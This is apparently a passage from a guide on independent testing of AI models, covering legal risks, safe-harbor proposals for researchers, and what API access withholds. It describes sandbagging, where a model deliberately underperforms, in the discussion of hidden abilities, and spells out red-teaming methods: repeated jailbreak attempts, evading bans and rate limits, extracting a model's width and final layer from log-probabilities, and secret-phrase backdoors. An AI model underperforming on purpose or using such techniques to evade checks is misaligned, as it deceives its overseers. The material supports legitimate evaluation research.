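In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Its policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also may not cover much AI testing, because a model that gives biased or dangerous advice doesn't necessarily have a security flaw in the usual sense.

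Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates a further risk because it bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which could include a provider's software. Researchers petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office concluded that the obstacles the researchers described came mainly from providers' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201. An exemption would therefore have done little about account suspensions.

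Some tests are illegal even if the provider permits them, because a company cannot waive criminal law. For example, asking an image generator for sexual images of children can be a crime even if the purpose is to check that it refuses.

### Customers in Europe

Irish law governs OpenAI's agreement with API customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and the agreement names the courts of Dublin instead of those in San Francisco. The restrictions on testing and the arbitration clause are the same as for customers elsewhere.

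The choice of Irish law determines how the contract is interpreted, but criminal liability depends on the laws of the countries involved. In Ireland, the Criminal Justice (Offences Relating to Information Systems) Act 2017 makes it an offence to access an information system by infringing a security measure "without lawful authority or reasonable excuse". An evaluator in Dublin could argue that OpenAI's safe harbor gave her lawful authority, or that safety research is a reasonable excuse. The first argument seems stronger if she followed OpenAI's rules on reporting and confidentiality.

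## The 2024 safe harbor proposal and what followed

In March 2024, 23 researchers asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their products in good faith and not to close those people's accounts. Longpre and colleagues call the first promise a legal safe harbor and the second a technical safe harbor. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief by six of the 23.

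The idea comes from computer security. Many software companies publish vulnerability disclosure policies, in which they invite outsiders to look for security holes, explain how to report them, and often promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules. In 2022, researchers proposed something similar for people who study social media platforms.

Longpre and colleagues feared that AI companies would treat researchers as social media companies had. They cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them. AI companies also have more control than social media companies over who studies them, because researchers can see only a model's answers to their own prompts and usually need an account to get them, while anyone can look at public posts on a social network.

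### What seven companies promised in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues read the published policies of seven companies to see what protection evaluators already had.

| Company | Legal protection for research | Explains how it enforces its rules | Tells users why it acted | Accepts appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security, and some research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security only | Yes | No | No |
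| Meta | Security and some privacy flaws | No | No | No |
| Google | Unclear | No | In general terms | No |
| Cohere | No legal promise, but allows attacks on its models if testers report harmful answers | No | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

The entry for Google is unclear because the paper's main text includes it among companies with safe harbors, while the appendix doesn't.

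Most of the existing promises covered traditional security problems, such as a way into other customers' accounts, but not harmful answers. A researcher who found a flaw in the login page therefore had more protection than one who found that the model would write hate speech.

The paper links to evidence for each entry so that others can check it, but companies have since changed their policies. Anthropic, for example, now accepts appeals and publishes figures on them.

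The evidence that these policies deter research is weaker. It comes from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with such research (see "Usage rules, account suspensions and legal risk"). Longpre and colleagues call this an imperfect sample, and they list themes without saying how many people raised each one.

One theme was that researchers who didn't know whether they could safely publish an attack sometimes told only close contacts, so others couldn't reproduce the work and the public learned of the problem late or not at all. Another was a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its research programs.

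### The legal promise

A company that adopted the proposed legal safe harbor would promise not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. The promise has four clauses:

- The company won't make a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) for getting round technical protections.
- It considers the research "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws.
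- It waives any part of its terms of service or usage policy that would forbid the research, but only for the purpose of that research.
- If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, the company will take steps to make known that she acted in good faith.

The first three clauses deal with the main claims that a company itself could bring. The third is probably the most useful to an evaluator, because a forbidden prompt is more clearly a breach of contract than a form of hacking. The fourth is much less useful to her, because the AI company's statement doesn't bind a copyright owner who sues her over images that a model produced, though it may help her defence.

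The open letter seemed to ask for more than this. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes it as saying that a legal safe harbor would "indemnify" good-faith research. Indemnifying someone usually means covering their losses, but none of the four clauses offers to pay a researcher's legal costs. The abstract of the paper's first version also used the word, but the version Longpre and colleagues published at a machine learning conference that July used "protecting" instead.

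### What the researcher promises in return

The proposed safe harbor would protect research into any system behaviour, including behaviour the usage policy forbids. In return, researchers would have to test only the systems it covers and avoid disrupting them, destroying data or violating anyone's privacy. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it immediately and delete any copies they had.

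The researcher must also report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This makes sense for a new jailbreak, because it gives the company time to fix the problem before attackers learn of it.

Waiting 90 days to publish makes less sense for many of the measurements in earlier sections. If our evaluator finds that a model gives dangerous advice on 4% of her questions about medicines, patients would benefit from knowing straight away, and attackers would gain very little. The company may also have replaced the model by the time she can publish. The proposal doesn't make clear whether an error rate counts as a vulnerability that she has to keep confidential.

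### The technical promise

A promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from suspending an account or slowing it down, as Longpre and colleagues point out. For most evaluators this is the more immediate problem, because a suspension can end a study the same day. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would also promise:

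- not to limit research because the results may be against its interests
- to run a research access program with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals
- to offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account for alleged misuse
- to reinstate accounts that it penalized for good-faith research

The paper describes two ways to put this into practice. In one, trusted organisations such as universities and nonprofits decide in advance which researchers get access. Each organisation has its own API keys and is responsible for any misuse of them. The paper suggests that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares resources between AI developers and researchers, could help choose the first organisations. The University of Michigan set a precedent by acting as an intermediary for independent research on Meta's user data.

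The other way relies mainly on appeals. A researcher registers her plan before she starts, giving her API key, affiliation, timeline and any sensitive topics she will test. If the company's systems flag her account, staff check whether she belongs to a recognised institution, whether the forbidden requests match the topic and dates in her plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules.

If she passes all three checks and the company still has concerns, it can suspend her and then contact her institution or supervisor. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and the paper suggests 30 days as a fair timeline. That would be much better than no appeal, but a 30-day wait is still too long for a drift study.

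### Who decides what counts as good faith

In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing such clauses the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. A company has an obvious reason to doubt the motives of a researcher who has just embarrassed it, so a promise it can withdraw on those grounds gives her little protection.

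Under the 2024 proposal, a researcher could defend her conduct in court by showing that she had followed the published rules. This is fairer, but it helps only someone who can afford to go to court, and the paper doesn't offer a cheaper way to settle a legal dispute. An independent reviewer could settle disputes over accounts more quickly.

Choosing the reviewers is also hard. Longpre and colleagues admit that vetting by outside organisations would have severe limitations if companies picked only a few partners or left out their critics. A university that is responsible for everything its researchers do with its API keys may also turn down the riskiest projects, which could be the ones that most need protection.

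Requiring evaluators to belong to an institution would exclude some good ones. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, is one of the paper's 23 authors, but he might have failed the first of the three checks because he works outside a research institution.

An evaluator who registers her API key with the company also gives up the advantages of an ordinary account. She could instead register her plan and key with a university, which would reveal them to the company only after a suspension. The company wouldn't know in advance which account was hers, but it would have to trust the university's records.

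### Could misusers take advantage of it?

Longpre and colleagues base the protection on what people do, so someone who wants instructions for a weapon could not qualify just by claiming to be a researcher. The protection applies only to people who obey the law and the disclosure rules, which a company or court can check afterwards. Someone who used the instructions, or never reported the flaw, would have no protection.

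This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor. Lawsuits come after the misuse, so someone misusing a model gains little by falsely claiming to be a researcher. The answer is less convincing for the technical safe harbor, because suspending an account can prevent harm that a later investigation can't undo.

The safe harbor would leave the model's refusals and filters in place, but it could give an attacker many more chances to get past them. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of working. If the company suspends someone after 20 attempts, they have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. With 500 attempts, the chance is over 99%.

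Vetting people in advance reduces this risk, as does the pre-registration scheme, which would let a company suspend any flagged account that had no plan on file. Both do so by giving the technical safe harbor to fewer people. Longpre and colleagues concede that they haven't fully engaged with the counterarguments and that the trade-off needs more empirical study. They also acknowledge that giving more researchers access makes it harder to ensure that everyone follows the disclosure rules, and therefore harder to protect a company's sensitive information.

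### What a company can't promise

A company can waive its own legal claims, but it can't exempt researchers from criminal law. In some places, criminal law forbids certain tests of image and video generators, whatever their purpose. Some violations of the DMCA are also crimes.

Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, create safe harbors of their own. They say that guaranteed protection may need a statute, but that a policy statement could also help, as the Justice Department's 2022 statement on security research did. A statement is quicker to produce than a law, but a later administration can withdraw it, and a federal statement doesn't bind state or foreign prosecutors. The proposal is based on American law and leaves other countries to future work.

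A developer's promise not to sue or suspend an evaluator doesn't bind a cloud company that resells access to the model. An evaluator who buys through a reseller would need to check both companies' rules, or run the risky part of the test through the developer's own API.

### How companies responded

In late January 2024, OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues judged the resulting policy the closest to a full legal safe harbor among the seven companies, but found its scope ambiguous. For example, an evaluator with no academic post couldn't be sure that "academic model safety research" covered her work.

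By February 2025, Klyman and colleagues were describing the protection as covering "model issues research" and, in limited cases, academic research on model safety. It therefore extends beyond security flaws, but it is a legal safe harbor, not a promise to keep accounts open.

After the paper's release, Anthropic began paying rewards for new "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many questions, in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. This extended its reward program to a narrow range of harmful behaviour, but not to findings such as how often Claude gives bad medical advice.

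Anthropic's disclosure policy also fits statistical work poorly. The policy asks researchers to take only the actions "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. One successful attack is enough to show that, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the attack works 2% or 40% of the time has to repeat it hundreds of times, which arguably breaks the rule. The policy also asks researchers not to tell anyone else about the vulnerability without notice from Anthropic, though the company says it supports their right to disclose what they find and only wants to coordinate the timing.

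None of this met the letter's requests. Eleven months after the letter appeared, Klyman and colleagues found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. They noted that many leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but called the results uneven. They wanted lawmakers to require safe harbors if companies wouldn't adopt them voluntarily, just as the European Union had already required protections for social media research.

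The Federation of American Scientists published a similar proposal. It asked Congress to create a safe harbor for research on generative AI as part of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed law on access to social media data.

### What US agencies clarified

US officials gave researchers part of what they wanted in October 2024. The Copyright Office's refusal to recommend a DMCA exemption for AI research, described in "Usage rules, account suspensions and legal risk", came with a helpful explanation. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office said that three common techniques don't by themselves violate section 1201:

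- using prompts to get past a model's guardrails
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting round limits on how fast a customer can send requests

If this reading is right, the first clause of the legal safe harbor is less important for ordinary jailbreak research than it seemed in March 2024. But the reading is an agency's interpretation, not an exemption, so a researcher who relied on it might still have to defend it in court. All three techniques can also break a provider's terms, and the agency's explanation doesn't settle whether any of them violates the CFAA.

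The Justice Department had supported specific protections for AI research and later said it was exploring how to protect people who disclose AI flaws from charges under the CFAA. In January 2026, Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the department's 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws to companies, had asked the department for clearer guidance.

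### A system for reporting flaws

A safe harbor protects someone who reports a flaw, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 experts in machine learning, law, security and other fields, addressed this problem. It called for a new standard of protection for researchers, better reporting, and shared infrastructure to coordinate it, according to the Knight Institute's *Responsible AI regulation supporting independent researchers*. The experts also wanted developers to report what they had done about the flaws, according to Stanford HAI's *A framework to report AI's flaws*.

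Coordination matters more for AI than for most software because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. An evaluator might find a prompt that gets dangerous answers from three companies' models. Without a shared reporting system, she has to find each company's reporting channel and follow its rules, and a fourth company whose model has the same weakness may never hear about it. If the companies set different confidentiality periods, the longest could delay her whole paper.

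The 34 experts could not bind any company, so their paper protected no one's account. But it influenced the people who could write usable rules, or at least shared ideas with them. According to Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, HackerOne took part in the workshop behind the paper.

### The EU code of practice

On 10 July 2025, the European Commission released a code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies can voluntarily sign it as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this chapter would cover about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

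The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code's terms on outside evaluation. A signatory must have independent evaluators assess its model for systemic risk, unless the model is already proven to be comparably safe or it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The signatory must also give the evaluators much deeper access than a customer gets, and the evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

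This goes further than the 2024 proposal in one respect, because the company has to look for evaluators rather than just tolerate them. Systemic risk is also broader than computer security and includes dangers such as help with biological weapons, but it probably excludes everyday errors such as wrong advice about medicines.

The arrangement is for evaluators the company has accepted. Someone who buys ordinary access and sends dangerous requests can't assume that any protection they get also covers her account.

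### HackerOne's framework of January 2026

HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. HackerOne's customers can adopt this standard text alongside an older one for security research, which the company introduced in 2022 and describes as widely adopted. The table compares the text in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* with the 2024 proposal.

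| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's text |
|---|---|---|
| Research it covers | Any behaviour of the system, including what the usage policy forbids | Testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" |
| Conflicting terms | Waived for the research | Waived "on a limited basis" |
| Legal action by the company | None under the DMCA, and the research counts as authorized under the CFAA | None, including for getting round technical protections |
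| Reporting the researcher | No clause | The company won't report her for the research |
| Legal action by someone else | The company makes her good faith known | The same, if she asks and the company has the information |
| Suspended accounts | Reasonable efforts to avoid them, with appeals and reinstatement | No clause |
| Independent review | Yes | No clause |

The phrase "unintended outcome" matters most for evaluators because it covers biased or dangerous answers as well as security flaws. The promise not to report a researcher is also a useful addition. It doesn't change the criminal law, but it may make authorities less likely to hear about a harmless test.

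HackerOne's text defines good faith rather than leaving it to the company's sole discretion. It gives examples of conduct that may not qualify, such as withholding findings until the company pays, or copying a model to build a competing product. But it doesn't specify who decides a disputed case. Researchers who are unsure are supposed to ask the company first, which would be awkward for someone who wants to test the product anonymously.

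The protection also applies only to research that the evaluator reports to the company while its program is active. A journalist who tests a chatbot and publishes the results without reporting them to the company would have to rely on the ordinary terms.

HackerOne's announcement doesn't name any company that had adopted the framework. It lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers, but customers have to adopt the framework separately. CyberScoop wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over their research programs, and neither company responded to its request for comment. Companies that adopt the framework can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so an evaluator can check for one before she starts.

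Suppose a researcher finds a company's banner and sends 300 dangerous requests to measure how often the model refuses. If she reports her results and otherwise meets the definition of good faith, the company has promised not to sue her. But if an automated system closes her account after the fortieth request, HackerOne's text doesn't require the company to reopen it, and she can't calculate a refusal rate for the other 260.

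## What the API withholds and when more access is needed

A complete safe harbor would protect an evaluator's use of the API, but she would still see only what the API returns. The table lists the main things providers withhold from ordinary customers and, for each, a question it would help answer.

| Withheld | Question left open | What customers could get in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations (the values a model computes while processing a text) | Does the model recognise a test without writing so? | Only models with published weights |
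| Unrestricted retraining | Would a little retraining bring back a skill that the developer tried to remove? | OpenAI's last new option, from June 2025, was for GPT-4.1 models |
| Full log-probabilities | How close did the model come to a dangerous answer? | None for GPT-6 Astra, partial values for some older models |
| Raw reasoning text | Did the model fail, or decide not to try? | A summary from OpenAI's reasoning models |
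| Versions without safeguards | What could the model do for someone who got past the filters? | Specialised models, for approved customers |
| Training data | Did the developer remove material on dangerous pathogens? | Whatever the developer publishes |
| Internal test results | Did the developer find the same fault and leave it out of its report? | Whatever the developer publishes |

OpenAI's API still has a setting for log-probabilities, but not every model supports it. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. Neither of the cheap monitoring methods described in "Checking which model is answering" will therefore work on it, because one needs log-probabilities and the other a low temperature.

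A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, wrote that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered log-probabilities since o1-preview. Some later models return them to a limited extent when the customer turns reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the generated token. When users also requested alternative tokens, GPT-5.1 returned up to five, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 often produced server errors. An evaluator who relies on this inconsistent support could lose it partway through a study.

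Anthropic's API didn't return log-probabilities in 2025. Google's API rejected requests for them with Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to a user in *Get logprobs at output token level*. Google's OpenAI-compatible interface didn't support them either when Jiri_Podivin asked on Google's forum in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. Both posts are about older software, so an evaluator should send the current model a trial request before planning a study that needs log-probabilities.

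### What output scores reveal about a model

Companies have a reason to restrict log-probabilities, because enough of them reveal part of a model's design. At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, its hidden state. The number h is the model's width. The model then multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix W to get one score for every token in its vocabulary:

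scores = W × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a width of about 4,096, while OpenAI's models had vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens.

Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its matrix turns the hidden state (a, b) into the scores a, b and 2a + b. Because the third score is always twice the first plus the second, every set of scores lies on the same plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who saw enough of the scores would notice the pattern and conclude that the width is 2.

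In a large model of hidden width h, once an evaluator has h independent sets of token scores, every further set is a weighted sum of those, so the number of independent sets gives the width. Log-probabilities preserve this pattern because each one is the token's score minus a number shared by every token at that position.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tested their method for estimating a model's width on six open models whose widths they could check. The estimate was exact or off by one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

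They then tested OpenAI's models with the company's permission. They found that two older models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and for under $20 they recovered the final matrix of both in a mathematically equivalent form. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

A model's width often gives a clue to its total number of parameters, which companies keep secret partly for competitive reasons. But Carlini and colleagues recovered only one layer, saw no obvious way to recover the others, and thought that knowing this layer had no immediate practical consequences.

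Finlayson and colleagues mention two other uses of full scores that could worry a company. A competitor can train a copy of the model on them, and an outsider can use them to reconstruct hidden prompts. Even partial scores may reveal more than a user expects. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's 20 highest scores could often predict, better than chance, details that the question hadn't asked about.

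### Which measurements evaluators lost

The first loss came in 2023, when OpenAI stopped letting customers see log-probabilities for text they supplied themselves. An evaluator could have used these to check whether a model assigned suspiciously high probability to the wording of a benchmark question, which would suggest that the question was in its training data.

After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make it harder or more expensive. The attack depended on logit bias, a setting that lets a customer raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues suggest several defences, including removing logit bias, forbidding customers to combine it with log-probabilities, and adding noise to the scores.

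Removing logit bias would have stopped all the attacks in Carlini and colleagues' paper and let evaluators keep access to log-probabilities. But customers used logit bias for legitimate purposes, such as limiting a model to certain words. The researchers also warn that other settings might leak the same information.

Without log-probabilities, rare answers are much harder to measure. Suppose a model chooses between two doses of a medicine and picks the dangerous one 0.1% of the time. If the API returns the log-probability of each dose, a single reply is enough to measure this, with the dangerous dose at about −6.9. Otherwise, the evaluator needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous dose at least once.

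This loss matters less for models that reason before they answer. By the time such a model writes down a dose, its reasoning has usually determined which one. The log-probability at that point is therefore a poor measure of how often different reasoning would have led to the other dose.

Evaluators also lost a way to identify a model. The plane in the toy example corresponds to a higher-dimensional space in a real model. That space differs between models and changes when the developer retrains the final layer. Finlayson and colleagues showed with open models that outsiders can use the space as a signature to identify which model produced a set of scores. They argue that providers should treat this as a feature, because it would let customers check for unannounced updates.

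In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights. With the model's scores for every possible next token from before and after the change, an outsider could have checked whether the final layer was the same. Customers who see only the answers must trust OpenAI or compare large samples of text, and they could still miss a small change.

### Hidden reasoning and safeguards

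OpenAI lets API customers request a summary of a model's reasoning but doesn't give them the raw text. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that raw reasoning can help evaluators distinguish a real lack of ability from a refusal or apparent underperformance. If a model fails a hacking exercise, its reasoning might show that it didn't know the technique, or that it found it and decided not to use it. A summary might include this, but the customer can't see what it leaves out.

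Asking the model to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers. OpenAI withholds the raw text, probably partly because competitors could train on it.

Safeguards can also interrupt a test. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment during supported agent tasks, and these checks can stop a conversation for review. An evaluator testing for misaligned behaviour may therefore lose the run just as that behaviour starts to appear. Her result would still describe the monitored product, but it wouldn't show what the model would have done if the run had continued.

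### Why queries may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because an evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Some faults appear only on inputs that are almost impossible to guess. A backdoor, for example, might make a model misbehave only when a request contains a secret phrase of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible phrases, and trying them all at 2.25 cents per answer would cost $22.5 trillion.

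Someone with the weights can search for attacks more efficiently than a customer using the API. She can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change in each part of the input would affect the chance of a harmful answer. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searching an open model this way and then trying the same prompts on the closed models. An API customer can therefore get some of the benefit of white-box access, though she will miss attacks that work only on the closed model. Casper and colleagues also accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

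Retraining a model gives stronger evidence about its hidden abilities than prompting it does. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a few harmful examples undid almost all of this training. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a customer's test may therefore still be able to fulfill them. That ability matters most if someone steals the weights or the developer lets customers retrain the model.

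Casper and colleagues' case for studying a model's internal values is less settled. Their example is a model that might flatter its users' political views. A black-box evaluator can only collect answers that show no flattery. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier reading the model's internal values couldn't tell conservative users from liberal ones. But a capable model probably registers a user's stated politics, so the classifier would succeed, which would show only that the model has the information, not that it uses it to flatter people. Casper and colleagues agree that these methods are imperfect.

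Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, can reveal problems at their source. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. An API customer might see a disturbing answer but couldn't trace it to a particular dataset.

The strongest later evidence comes from experiments on open models. Charnock and colleagues cite Che and colleagues (2025) and Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) as showing that white-box attacks can uncover dangerous abilities that input-output tests miss. They also cite Taylor and colleagues (2025) on using a model's internal values to help detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The same methods may well work on closed models, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried them on one.

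Vals AI's test of Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench also supports Casper and colleagues' argument. The test left a wide range of possible values for the model's own score, and more queries to the same product could not have narrowed that range.

### The case for black-box testing

Black-box tests of a purchased product measure what users encounter, including the filters, hidden instructions and routing around the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can wrongly treat a test configuration as the deployed product. They therefore propose that auditors with deeper access must also confirm that the model they examined is the one the company deployed.

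Black-box methods also work across different companies' models because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, they don't depend on how a model works inside. Our evaluator can send the same 500 questions about medicines to five companies' models, whereas a white-box comparison would need agreements with all five. She can also choose new tests herself instead of relying on the companies' records. And she creates fewer security risks than someone with deeper access.

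An evaluator who uses the public API doesn't need an invitation from the company, although usage rules limit what she can ask. The company can't delay an ordinary benchmark by taking three months to negotiate a contract, or exclude a critic by quietly not inviting them.

While lobbying the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is plausible for measuring how often a product misreads a prescription, but it seems wrong for detecting a backdoor that no tester has triggered.

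*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more modest and does not settle when auditors need more than black-box access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues, who want deeper access when an audit calls for more scrutiny.

### Four ways to get more access

An evaluator who needs more access than a customer gets has four main options, all of which make her more dependent on the company in some way.

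| Route | What it adds | Cost in independence |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher programs | Funding or contact with staff, usually with black-box access | The company chooses the participants |
| Trusted-access schemes | Specialised models or looser safeguards | The company approves both the user and the purpose |
| Government institutes | Models before release, versions without safeguards and details of how the safeguards work | The company decides when to grant access and for how long |
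| Contracted audits | Confidential documents and staff interviews, and possibly internal access | The company may pay the auditor |

Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge and Red Teaming Network as examples of researcher programs. As far as the public knew in January 2024, such programs offered black-box access and limited documentation. These programs can make a test cheaper, but an evaluator shouldn't expect them to provide what the API withholds.

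OpenAI's Daybreak program is a trusted-access scheme for people who defend computer systems. Its first tier, Daybreak Blue, gives them general-purpose models for work such as finding flaws and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and offers models trained for tasks such as proving that someone could exploit a flaw. OpenAI's similar scheme for biology lets approved organisations use GPT-6 Rosalind for internal research.

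These models can't show what the public model would do without its filters. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Cyber specifically for security work, so it might beat GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, on a hacking test even if neither had filters. The permitted purposes are also narrow. An evaluator who wants to publish a comparison would need to ask whether the comparison counts as internal research or an authorized security project.

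Government institutes have received much deeper access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US institutes several versions of safety classifiers, along with classifier scores, known weaknesses and design details. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results from testing GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off, a setup unavailable to ordinary customers.

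A government institute doesn't need the company's money but, like other invited testers, it depends on the company for access and time. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most such evaluations.

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that the simplest kind of contracted audit they propose would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that a more thorough one might cost $1 million or more. The GPT-6 Astra test described earlier would cost $5,100 in API fees, not counting the evaluator's time.

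An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between audit and industry jobs, and standard contract terms that keep companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Someone other than the company would have to fund the deepest audits they propose.

Special access can also keep the evaluator's questions confidential, which ordinary API access can't do. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK institute, in which secure hardware protected both sides' confidential material. So far, OpenMined has tried this only on small systems that aren't in public use.

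### Which level of access suits which claim

Two papers from January 2026 propose standard levels for outside testing. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access that a company can give an evaluator, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | API access to several versions, including one without training to refuse, with raw reasoning and the option to turn classifiers off | System prompt, topics in the training data and a description of the safeguards | At least 20 working days |
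| AL2 | Log-probabilities, custom retraining, control over sampling and the classifiers' responses | Detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, more flexible retraining and full access to the classifiers | Detailed contents of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues call AL1 black-box access, but it includes far more than a customer gets. They place tests of the commercial product in a separate category, in which outsiders have no access before release. They argue that such tests can't reliably measure dangerous capabilities, because safeguards can hide what a model can do and rate limits can keep samples too small. The objection about safeguards is strong, but whether rate limits are a problem depends on the test. Many customers could send the 5,000 requests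 in our earlier example within a day.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions:

- AAL-1 is an audit of one system over a few weeks or months, mostly through an API. It can find obvious dangers, but the auditor largely takes the company's statements on trust.
- AAL-2 takes months and adds gray-box access, internal records and staff interviews. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and looks at its wider practices.
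- AAL-3 is continuous oversight for several years, with white-box access to all of the company's models.
- AAL-4 adds checks on hardware and unannounced inspections, so that auditors could detect even deliberate deception.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

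The two scales don't match. For example, AAL-1 includes raw output scores, but the other scale doesn't include log-probabilities until AL2. Stephen Casper co-wrote both papers and was a lead author of the 2024 argument against relying on black-box access, so the two papers don't independently confirm that auditors need more access.

Neither paper uses the six kinds of claim from "Choosing which product to test and which claim to check", but we can match the levels to them.

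| Claim | What deeper access adds | Lowest level that provides it |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour occurs | Whether it occurs in a version without safeguards | AL1 |
| How often it occurs | Better estimates for rare answers, with fewer repeats | AL2 |
| One product beats another | A comparison of the models without their filters | AL1 at both companies |
| A product changed | Evidence from inside the company about what it deployed | AAL-2 |
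| A behaviour never occurs | More ways to find a counterexample, but still no proof | AL3 |
| Why it occurs | Whether a filter caused it, or something in the model or its training data | AL1 for the filter, AL3 for the rest |

The last row shows how an evaluator could save money and keep more of her independence by asking only for the access she needs. Suppose she suspects that a filter removes warnings from answers about medicines. At AL1, she can send the same questions many times with the classifiers on and off. If the warnings appear only when the classifiers are off, she has found the cause without seeing the weights. If they are missing either way, she may need AL3 to look for the cause in the model or its training data.

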